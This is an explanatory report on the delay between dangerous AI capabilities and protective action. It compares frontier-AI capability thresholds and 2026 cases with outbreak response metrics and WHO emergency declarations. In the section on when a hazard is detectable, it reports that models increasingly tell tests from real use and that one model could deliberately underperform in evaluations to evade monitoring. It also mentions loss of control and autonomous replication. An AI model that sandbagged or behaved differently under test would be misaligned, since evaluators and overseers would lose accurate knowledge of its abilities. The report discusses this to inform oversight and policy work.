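# Shortening the delay between dangerous AI capabilities and institutional response

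## Capability thresholds, warning systems and the response lag

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can gain a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help, well before anyone has protected against it. The response lag is the time between when someone could first have detected the hazard and when protection is in place. AI companies, governments and the operators of software, hospitals and power grids can all add to it. The lag is too long if the hazard can do serious harm before protection is in place. A six-month lag is short enough for a hazard that can do serious harm a year after it is first detectable, but far too long for one that can do so after a month.

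Health authorities and weather services have worked on such delays for decades, and most warning terms come from them. The terms used for AI are newer and less settled.

### Frontier models and capability thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text and code, analyse images and carry out many other tasks, whereas older systems did one thing each. Developers have to test a model to find out what it can do, because they cannot tell from its design. How and why a model acquires a new capability is often hard to predict, even for the company that built it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, lists this among the main gaps in the evidence.

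A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet, and treats the difference in their results as the model's contribution. Specialists may also spend days trying to get the best possible performance out of a model, which evaluators call elicitation. A good result proves that the model has an ability, but a bad result is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

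A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer means to apply stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found thresholds in nine of twelve companies' published policies, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI does not deploy it until the company has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Policy writers call such conditional promises if-then commitments. A capability crossing is the moment a model first reaches a threshold, even if nobody knows it has.

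Hacking offers the best-documented example. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws, but those flaws may have been in its training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. While working through these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon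 as the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on September 1 that the model met the threshold. The company released it two days later with added protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The evidence is weaker in biology because the experiment that would settle the matter would be unethical. OpenAI's High threshold is meaningful help to a "novice", someone with a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. The company warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching this level, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which rated High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Bengio and colleagues report that several other developers also released models with extra safeguards that year after tests could not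 rule out meaningful help to novices, though the tests did not prove such help either.

Loss of control is the hardest of the three to write a threshold for. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Some companies track a concrete precursor, autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used how far AI speeds up AI research as a proxy. Under its policy as of early 2026, once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the company had to identify the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

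Later events confirmed that remark. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company bases this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day before the filing, Anthropic had written of its newest released model that it did not consider the threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true, but they make it hard to date the crossing.

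Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on the policy and its version. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared set its lower biology threshold at significant help to people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, set one at help to an individual with only introductory biology experience. A model that could help the graduate but not the beginner would cross Anthropic's threshold but not G42's. Anthropic's policy has also changed over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Anyone who measures the response lag from a threshold crossing should therefore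 name the policy version.

### The parts of a warning system

An evaluation result can protect people only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Disaster research divides warning systems into detection, emergency management and public response. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) describes the steps for an accident at a nuclear power plant. Staff at the plant notice an abnormal condition and judge whether it threatens the public. If it does, they work out whom to notify and tell the responsible officials. Those officials decide whether the danger warrants a warning, how to send it and what people should do. The people who receive the warning may or may not respond.

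Mileti and Peek note that the plant has no direct link to the population at risk, and the same applies to AI. Any warning normally starts with a message from the plant to state, city or county officials, who then warn the public. Failures tend to occur at such handoffs. Scientists were watching Mount St. Helens closely before it erupted in May 1980, but residents of eastern Washington got no warning of the ash that fell on them.

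For frontier AI, detection falls mostly to the developers' own evaluators, along with outside testers such as METR and government institutes. Management is split between company executives and public agencies. The "public" that must respond is often specialised, for example the software makers who must fix a flaw and the hospitals that must install the fix. The largest difference from the nuclear case is that an AI developer often handles both detection and management. OpenAI measured Astra, judged the result and tightened its own controls within days, without having to notify a county official. This arrangement is fast, but it lets the organisation with the most to lose from a warning decide whether to issue one, and a hospital may learn of the hazard only if the developer discloses it.

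### Hits, misses and false alarms

Anyone who may issue a warning faces two possibilities about the world and two about their own conduct, which makes four outcomes.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning issued** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning issued** | Miss | Correct silence |

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, give the two ratios that the US National Weather Service derives from this table:

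False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Probability of detection = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

They report that 74% of American tornado warnings over the preceding five years were false alarms, so 26 of every 100 warnings were hits. If, to use an invented number, ten more tornadoes struck without any warning, the probability of detection would be 26 ÷ 36, or about 72%. Forecasters can therefore have a poor false alarm ratio but a respectable probability of detection, which they can always raise by warning more often. Both ratios can be calculated without knowing how many times forecasters were right not to warn, a number nobody can determine.

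The arithmetic of scoring warnings is easy, but agreeing on what counts as the event is harder. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down inside the warned area during the period the warning covers. An AI warning likewise needs a named event, a place or system where it would occur, and an end date. If the event was "OpenAI rates one of its models High", OpenAI's biology warning of June 2025 was a hit, with about a month's notice. But OpenAI both issued the warning and graded the event, so a sceptic could fairly ask for an outside rating. If the event was an attack with a biological weapon, the warning has not come true, and the safeguards it prompted may be part of the reason. Sheltering from a tornado doesn't stop it from touching down, but an attacker may give up when the flaw is fixed, so a successful AI warning can be counted as a false alarm.

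### Seven moments and one condition

These ratios measure how good the decision to warn was, but not whether anyone finished protecting themselves. Determining that requires dates. The table lists the seven moments that matter between a new capability and the harm it makes possible, with a hypothetical example in the last column.

| Moment | What happens | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | A model first reaches the capability threshold | −20 |
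| Detectable | Existing data and methods could reveal the hazard | 0 |
| Detected | Someone recognises it | 30 |
| Notified | A body responsible for acting receives the first report | 40 |
| Decided | That body settles on a protective action | 100 |
| Protection in place | The action has reduced the harm as far as intended | 220 |
| Harm possible | The hazard can do serious harm | 200 |

The response lag is the sum of the four delays between "detectable" and "protection in place":

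Response lag = 30 + 10 + 60 + 120 = 220 days

Time available = 200 − 0 = 200 days

A response succeeds if the response lag is no longer than the time available. Here it fails by 20 days.

Halving the decision delay, from 60 days to 30, cuts the lag to 190 days and leaves ten to spare. Halving the notification delay saves only five days and leaves a lag of 215. Even instant notification would save only ten days, which is not enough. Halving a delay closes a 20-day gap only if the delay was at least 40 days long, so in this case only the decision and the protective work qualify. A reporting rule is easy to write and may still be worth having, but institutions should calculate how much time it would save before relying on it to close the gap.

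The delays can overlap, although the sum treats each as if it had to end before the next could begin. A team that starts building safeguards while executives are still deliberating shortens the total lag, even if each task takes just as long. In this example, 20 days of overlap would be enough. OpenAI did something similar in biology when it began strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the threshold. The time available is also a guess in any real case, and if harm becomes possible on day 180, the faster decision is no longer enough. Health authorities set fixed limits for the same sequence in their 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to report it and seven to complete the first response.

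A hazard can count as "detected" before it is confirmed. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Twenty-five days after saying this publicly, it concluded that the model had reached that level. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, the whole interval between the two findings would have been added to the lag. "Protection in place" means that the protection is working where the harm would occur, so a software fix that a hospital has not installed does not count. The first two moments can also occur in reverse order. In the table, nobody could have detected the crossing until 20 days after it happened. When a developer forecasts a crossing from the trend in its models' results, however, the hazard is detectable before the crossing, which lengthens the time available.

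### Lead time and other lags

Lead time, the period from the issue of a warning to the arrival of the hazard, is the term most easily confused with the response lag. If the authority in the invented case publishes its warning when it decides, on day 100, the lead time is 100 days. The protective work takes 120 days, which leaves the same 20-day shortfall as before. Hurricane planners similarly compare lead time with clearance time, the hours needed to evacuate an area. Lead time leaves out everything that happened before the warning, so it cannot show that the decision took two of the first three months.

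The sociologist William Ogburn described a much broader delay in his 1922 theory of cultural lag. As Kim (2025) summarises it in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, technology advances faster than institutions do, and society is badly adjusted in the meantime. The theory covers whole societies and has neither a starting event nor a deadline, so no one can use it to judge whether a particular response came in time. Kim tries to quantify the lag by simulating the European Union's AI Act. The baseline has 1.67 years between the launch of ChatGPT and the Act's entry into force, followed by a two-year rollout. Starting a year earlier cut the simulated burden on society by 64.2%, and finishing the rollout in one year instead of two cut it by 30.3%.

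Kim concludes that starting early matters more than executing quickly. This follows largely from counting partial coverage as a benefit. An early start brings all coverage forward by a year, while a quicker rollout brings the midpoint forward by only six months, though both strategies reach 90% coverage on the same day. Kim's preference for starting early is reasonable if partial coverage is useful, as when half of all hospitals have installed a fix. If one unprotected system is enough for a disaster, a day saved at any stage has the same value. The percentages come from assumed curves, as Kim acknowledges, and do not indicate what a real law would achieve.

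Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the statutes and regulations that govern it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, described a similar gap between the pace of technology and the ability to implement safeguards as "a critical challenge", in a statement carried by AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. His own team had trouble keeping up, and Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* introduced the team's first update between annual editions. The response lag is narrower than the pacing problem, because it is the delay between a particular hazard and the protection against it. A response can be on time even when law trails technology by a decade, since a developer may restrict a model without any new statute, and a new statute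 does little good if nobody reports the hazard.

The closest terms to the response lag come from economists, who divide a delay into an inside lag and an outside lag. The inside lag runs from a shock, such as the start of a recession, to the government's or central bank's response, and the outside lag runs from that response to its effect on the economy. In the invented case, the inside lag includes the 100 days up to the decision and whatever part of the next 120 days goes into writing the fix. The outside lag is the remaining time, while people install it. The split is a useful reminder that a decision takes time to have an effect. But economists measure from the shock, whether or not anyone could have seen it, and a recession has no single date after which help comes too late.

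### When is a hazard detectable?

Measuring the delay from when a capability became detectable is fairer to the people who have to respond, but it raises a problem that the economists avoid, which is that early signs look obvious in hindsight. Suppose a model's score on a hacking test jumps from 20% to 45% in March, and in September an outside team shows that the model can take over the controllers of a water plant. Whether the March jump was a warning depends on how often similar jumps led to dangerous abilities. If the developer saw forty jumps of that size in a year and only this one led to anything dangerous, an evaluator who reported every jump would have had a false alarm ratio of 97.5%, and March is the wrong date to start from. But if three out of four such jumps led to dangerous abilities, March is the right date and the developer lost six months.

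A hazard can be defined as detectable from the earliest date on which a competent evaluator would have reported it, using the data and methods of that date and without knowing what came later. An investigator can test a proposed date by giving reviewers the records up to that day, mixed with records of models that turned out harmless, and seeing whether they pick out the dangerous model. The definition does not settle how much testing effort to assume. If a new way of prompting the model, invented in August, exposed the ability, the hazard was not detectable in March. It was detectable in March if the method was already known and nobody spent the week needed to apply it. Investigators have to judge how many weeks of testing to expect, and a developer's own published testing commitments are a sensible place to start.

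Models that behave differently when tested make this worse. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. An ability that a model can hide from every existing method is not detectable in the sense used here, so it may cause harm before the measured lag begins. For Anthropic's July models, the start of the lag depends on when the evidence that persuaded METR became available. If that evidence existed in July and would have persuaded a reviewer then, almost four months of lag had passed by the time METR published. If METR's judgement relied on what became visible afterwards, the lag began later.

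The response lag and the time available both start when the hazard becomes detectable, so a dispute over that date does not affect whether the response came in time. Suppose the hazard in the invented case became detectable on day 20 rather than day 0. The lag is then 200 days against 180 available, and protection is still 20 days late. The detection delay, however, falls from 30 days to 10, which weakens the case for spending money on more testing when the decision took 60 days.

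## How quickly health authorities respond to outbreaks

Health authorities record dates for most of the steps in the response lag, so outbreaks give some idea of how long each step takes. They usually measure their speed against the 7-1-7 target, which public health specialists proposed in 2021. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify authorities and seven to respond, or 15 in all.

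Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, set out what each date means. A disease that is not normally present emerges on the day the first known patient develops symptoms. An endemic disease emerges as an outbreak when cases rise above their usual level by an amount fixed beforehand. Detection is the day anyone first records the event in any system, and notification is the day a public health authority responsible for acting first hears of it. The last seven days end when staff have completed whichever of these seven actions apply:

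- start an investigation or send out a team
- analyse how many people are ill, how badly and who is at risk, and make a first risk assessment
- confirm the cause in a laboratory
- start treating patients and controlling infection in health facilities
- start countermeasures in the affected communities, such as vaccination
- start informing and involving the public
- set up a way to coordinate the response

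Authorities only have to start four of the seven early response actions, not complete them. They can therefore meet the target while the outbreak is still growing, and the 15 days end well before protection is in place. The 15 days also start before the response lag does, since nobody can be expected to spot an outbreak from one patient's first fever.

### How often countries meet the target

Bochner and colleagues worked with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to establish the timelines of 41 public health events between 2018 and 2022. Detection took a median of 6 days, notification less than a day and early response 8 days. Just over half of the events met the detection target and just under half met the response target, but only 27% met both of these and the notification target. The officials chose events that represented their countries' main risks and had usable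 records, and they judged their own performance, so the percentages can't be generalized to the five countries' health systems.

Three studies followed in 2026, each of a country that had adopted the target. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues) covered Thailand, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues) covered Liberia, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* (Mom, Seng and colleagues) covered Cambodia. The table shows how many events met each target, out of those with the necessary dates.

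| | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Responded in 7 days | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 22/41 (54%) | 29/41 (71%) | 20/41 (49%) | 11/41 (27%) |
| Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 | 1,109/1,299 (85%) | 903/1,241 (73%) | 718/860 (83%) | 410/827 (50%) |
| Liberia, January 2024–June 2025 | 97/134 (72%) | 131/134 (98%) | 79/134 (59%) | 58/134 (43%) |
| Cambodia, January 2023–July 2025 | 36/58 (62%) | 51/58 (88%) | 50/58 (86%) | 28/58 (48%) |

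The shares that met all three targets could be much lower, because many events had incomplete dates. If every such event had missed a target, the share would fall from 50% to 29% of Thailand's 1,435 events, and from 48% to 21% in Cambodia, where officials had complete dates for only 58 of 134 events. That is the worst case, but slow responses and poor records may well go together. In Thailand, hotels had some of the least complete records, and only one of the seven hotel events with complete dates met all the targets. Two thirds of the Thai events involved a single patient, which is a different task from containing an outbreak across several districts.

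Speed varies widely by disease. In the five-country study, 6 of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met all three targets. None of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases did, and the median response to those took 31 days. One event went undetected for 157 days.

### Where the time goes

Officials began at least one action within a day of notification in 33 of the 41 events, but completed every action on time in only 20. Reporting when an institution "began responding" therefore leaves out the harder part, which is finishing on time.

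The causes of delay differ from step to step. Detection was mostly delayed in clinics and communities, where the most common obstacle was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Notification was delayed more often at the district or provincial level, typically because whoever had detected the event did not tell the right authority. Responders ran short of money, laboratory results, medicines and protective equipment. In Liberia, 106 of the 319 obstacles to response that staff cited concerned logistics and 103 concerned money, and staff specifically mentioned a lack of fuel and working motorbikes. In Thailand and Cambodia, the most common obstacle to detection was that patients sought care late, a problem that reporting rules for officials cannot fix.

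Responses sped up largely because of alert clinicians, clear reporting lines, and teams and money that were ready in advance. Help came most often from the national level, although the obstacles were most often local. The clearest figure comes from Nigeria, where a fund that pays for outbreak investigations at short notice cut the median time to respond from six days to two, according to Bochner and colleagues. Other improvements in Nigeria may have contributed, but the fund removes an obstacle that officials in several countries named independently.

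### Whether measuring delays shortens them

Nobody has yet shown that countries respond faster because they track 7-1-7, but measuring delays can expose faults. When officials in one Thai health region investigated why a diarrhoea outbreak in a camp was detected late, they found that aid workers had been using the wrong channel to reach local health staff, and the authorities changed the rules for sharing data.

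Liberia has the best records. It met all three targets in 41% of events in the first half of 2024, 36% in the second half and 50% in the first half of 2025, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the last period, 50 of the 60 events were mpox, which produces visible skin lesions and drew faster responses than other diseases, so the apparent rise may reflect an easier mix of outbreaks. Jetoh and colleagues estimate that they would need another two to three years of data to reliably detect a difference of one or two days.

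Cambodia's results look more encouraging. Officials there completed the early response on time in 4 of 8 events in 2023, 23 of 27 in 2024 and all 23 in the first seven months of 2025. But the study had no comparison group, eight events are a weak baseline, and the yearly detection figures do not add up to the study's own total. Delays were also falling before 7-1-7 existed. Jetoh and colleagues cite a global review in which the time from an outbreak's start to its detection fell to 19 days between 1996 and 2009. They also note that the effect of 7-1-7 on illness and deaths still needs study.

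### How an outbreak becomes an international emergency

The 7-1-7 target covers a country's own response. The International Health Regulations (2005), which are legally binding, govern what a government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza requires notification automatically. For other events, including Ebola, officials answer four questions:

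1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The deadline does not shorten the weeks that can pass before an assessment, but WHO may follow up unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them.

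Only WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, risk spreading disease to other countries and potentially require a coordinated international response. The director-general first consults the affected country. If they agree that the event qualifies, the director-general can declare the emergency and then ask a committee of experts what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee gives its view before the director-general decides. The recommendations are not binding, but Kekulé (2015) argues in *Learning from Ebola Virus* that the declaration puts considerable pressure on affected governments to cooperate and on other governments to provide funding.

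Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The main addition is a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a communicable disease that is spreading widely between and within countries, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The amendments also require countries to name a national authority to oversee the regulations, and they create a committee on implementation and a mechanism to coordinate funding. They did not change the 24-hour deadline.

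The level added by the 2024 amendments is unlikely to make WHO act sooner, because it sits above the emergency and so does not help a director-general who thinks an emergency declaration would be premature. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) recounts that, after the West African Ebola epidemic, a review panel chaired by Barbara Stocking recommended an intermediate alert for events that fall short of an emergency. Officials could issue such an alert while they are still unsure.

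### Four declarations

The time between WHO's first word of an outbreak and its declaration has varied more than tenfold.

| Outbreak | First known case | WHO hears of it | Cause identified | Emergency declared | Days from first word to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | February 24, 2009 | April 10 | April 14 | April 25 | 15 |
| Ebola, West Africa | December 26, 2013 | March 13, 2014 | March 21–22 | August 8 | 148 |
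| COVID-19 | December 2019 | December 31 | January 9, 2020 | January 30 | 30 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Central Africa | Unknown | May 5, 2026 | May 15 | May 17 | 12 |

The H1N1 influenza virus, or swine flu, circulated in Mexico for weeks before anyone recognised it. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* (Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs how it was detected. On April 1 a US Navy laboratory in San Diego that was trying out an experimental test found an influenza virus it could not classify in a child's sample. The sample passed through two laboratories in Wisconsin before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified a new swine virus on April 14. Meanwhile, on April 10, an automated news-scanning network alerted WHO to respiratory illness in the Mexican town of La Gloria. The United States formally notified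 WHO on April 21, and Mexico reported its own outbreak the next day. On April 23 laboratories matched the Mexican virus to the American one, and WHO declared an emergency on April 25.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the world could have responded at most about a week earlier, which would not have stopped the virus from reaching other countries. Before mid-April, the Mexican cases could easily have been mistaken for a late flu season. Veratect, a private firm, had issued an alert about La Gloria on April 6. In early May, the *Washington Post* quoted its medical director as saying "I suspect this is probably a false alarm," but that December he said he had been more worried than at any time in years of surveillance work.

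WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on December 31, 2019, from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11. WHO's emergency committee met on January 22 and 23 but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency, and WHO declared one a week later. WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11, a word that had no legal force under the regulations at the time. Many governments took their strongest measures only around then, about six weeks after the emergency declaration. In those countries, the longest delay came after the declaration, and an earlier one would have helped only if they had acted on it.

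### Why the 2014 declaration took until August

An 18-month-old boy in southern Guinea fell ill on December 26, 2013. Local health authorities suspected cholera or Lassa fever, both common in the area, and the health ministry didn't call WHO and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for help until 77 days after the boy fell ill. By March 24 there were 111 suspected cases and 79 deaths, and WHO officials feared that Ebola would spread to Sierra Leone and Liberia.

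Recorded cases fell in April, but the virus was still spreading and families were hiding their sick. MSF doctors in southern Guinea saw fewer patients, but those who came were close to death, which suggested that people were coming only when they could no longer hide the illness. By mid-May WHO was winding down its deployment of outside experts. In Sierra Leone, an American contractor found no Ebola in more than 160 samples, and WHO repeated the government's assurances without checking them. Sierra Leone confirmed its first case on May 25. By late July the three countries were recording more than 250 cases a week.

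Kekulé blames WHO's leadership and the affected governments. He says the conditions for an emergency were met in March. By his account, the director-general, Margaret Chan, had earlier dissolved WHO's epidemic response unit, and the governments under-reported cases because they feared restrictions on travel and trade. He also mentions that Chan had been accused of alarmism over swine flu. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* (Southall, DeYoung and Harris, 2017) also dates the missed opportunity to March, but it relies partly on Kekulé, so it is not independent confirmation. Stocking's panel found that WHO had lacked "independent and courageous decision-making". More sympathetic experts pointed to deep budget cuts and WHO's limited power over its member states.

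Honigsbaum thinks these accounts leave out how experts had come to classify the disease. In the 1990s American officials treated Ebola as a potential bioweapon and a threat to the world. By 2014 most specialists saw it as a rare disease of remote forests whose outbreaks ended on their own. Some two dozen earlier outbreaks had caused only about 2,200 infections, and in 1995 responders had quickly contained one in the city of Kikwit that had spread unnoticed for thirteen weeks. Honigsbaum argues that the regulations reflected this lower ranking, since countries had to report new influenza strains and polio automatically but had to apply the four questions to Ebola first.

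The part of this argument about the regulations is weak. Honigsbaum says that officials consider international spread only if the answers to the first two questions are yes, but yes answers to any two questions are enough to require a government to notify WHO. More importantly, WHO had known about the outbreak since March, so the notification rules cannot explain why it waited until August.

His point about expert opinion is much stronger, at least for the spring. A CDC specialist who went to Guinea in March came home in May believing that cases had peaked, and a former head of communicable diseases at WHO told a London meeting that month that Ebola was too virulent to keep spreading. Neither worked for Chan, and a bolder director-general with the same advice and falling case counts might also have waited.

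By June the case counts no longer supported that view, and officials gave other reasons for holding back. Sylvie Briand, who ran WHO's department for epidemic diseases, wrote in an email on June 4 that a declaration risked hurting the affected country without helping public health. Keiji Fukuda, an assistant director-general, warned that month that a declaration "could be seen as a hostile act". Both officials knew WHO could declare an emergency and were weighing the diplomatic consequences. So expert opinion probably accounts for most of the delay up to late May, and WHO's leadership for most of the 75 days between Sierra Leone's first confirmed case and the declaration.

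Even then, much of the help came too late. Germany decided to build a treatment centre with solid walls and concrete foundations in Monrovia, Liberia's capital. Builders finished it on December 23, but the epidemic had been declining since October, and the centre never treated an Ebola patient. Kekulé had advised the government to use tents, as MSF did, but officials dismissed this as impractical. Kekulé is not a neutral source, but British tent-based centres did open in Sierra Leone from November, while the epidemic there was still at its height. Nigeria had meanwhile used strict hygiene and contact tracing to contain its own outbreak, in which a traveller who collapsed at Lagos airport on July 20 infected 19 people.

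### Two outbreaks in May 2026

WHO moved much faster in 2026. On May 5 it received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri province, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola, on May 15. On May 15 and 16, Uganda reported two cases in its capital, Kampala, in travellers with no apparent link to each other, according to African Business' *WHO declares Ebola outbreak an international health crisis* (2026). WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the director-general consulted the affected countries and declared an emergency, but not a pandemic emergency, on May 17. The expert committee issued its first recommendations on May 22.

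That same month, the Andes strain of hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, the *MV Hondius*. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) compares the two events. By May 13 the ship had 11 cases and three deaths, a fatality rate of 27%. The Ebola outbreak had 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths, a rate of 33%. Both outbreaks affected several countries, and the hantavirus had probably spread from person to person on board. WHO did not declare an emergency over the hantavirus outbreak.

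Craig and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how far each virus could spread. Hantaviruses seldom pass between people and have never caused a large epidemic, whereas Ebola had already spread from a conflict zone with weak health services to a city of millions. Existing Ebola vaccines and treatments mostly target another species of the virus and may not work against Bundibugyo. Craig and colleagues also think the memory of the 2014 Ebola epidemic gave institutions a strong incentive to act early. This is their interpretation of WHO's choices, not WHO's own explanation, but it fits the regulations, which can require a government to report a serious and unusual event even if it doesn't need a coordinated international response.

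The 2026 declaration is also relevant to the dispute over why WHO was slow in 2014. Ebola had again broken out in a poor region with weak health services, and responders again had no proven vaccine, yet WHO took 12 days to make the declaration instead of 148. Neither the disease nor the lack of medicines can therefore have made the 2014 delay unavoidable. But WHO's leadership and the experts' view of Ebola had both changed since 2014, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered more.

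The 12-day figure makes the response look faster than it was. Craig and colleagues report that WHO feared the virus had been spreading undetected for weeks. At the declaration, there were more than twice as many suspected cases as WHO had known of in West Africa in late March 2014. Most of the time saved since 2014 came from deciding faster once an outbreak was known, but this one had already grown large by then.

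After that, results varied widely by country. In late August, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised the rapid control of the virus in Uganda, which had detected no new cases since July 16. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, there had been 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by November 17, six months after the declaration, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The report names rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Of the 720 deaths reported in the country over the preceding three weeks, 452 had occurred outside treatment centres, and many patients were still dying before anyone had isolated or treated them.

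## How quickly institutions have responded to AI capabilities

Nobody keeps a register of AI hazards like Liberia's register of outbreaks, so anyone timing a response has to piece the dates together from company announcements, court filings and government orders. Five cases from 2026 have enough dates to attempt this: a jump in a model's hacking ability, a break-in by AI agents, a result in cryptography, the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic, and a set of European rules that lawmakers postponed. These cases probably make institutions look quicker than they are, because all five drew public attention and any hazard that everyone missed is left out.

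### A jump in hacking ability

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's staff began using an early version of the model on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review to make sure that it would not damage internal systems. In testing, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, it limited access to selected organisations, for defensive work only. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction, so it depended on the judgement of the people in charge.

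Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners for the defensive programme of the same name, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations with access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and Anthropic had been talking to US officials. So the people who would have to fix the software began to learn of the hazard before the public did. Detection, the first notifications and the decision to restrict the model together took at most 42 days, counting from February 24.

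The delay could reasonably be measured from an earlier date. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, cites sophisticated hacking ability in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump in Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Software makers could have begun preparing then, though the size of the next jump was much harder to foresee.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI on June 11, 2026, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A hospital that had planned by the trend would have expected such a model around November, not in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant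 improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

Epoch AI's seven-month figure mostly reflects the model's ability to exploit known flaws. The model's advantage in finding new ones is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more searching, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

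### How governments reacted to Mythos

The first reaction came on the day of the announcement, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks in Washington to make sure they were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The meeting was easier to arrange because many of the executives were already in town for another one. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, later confirmed the warning on television.

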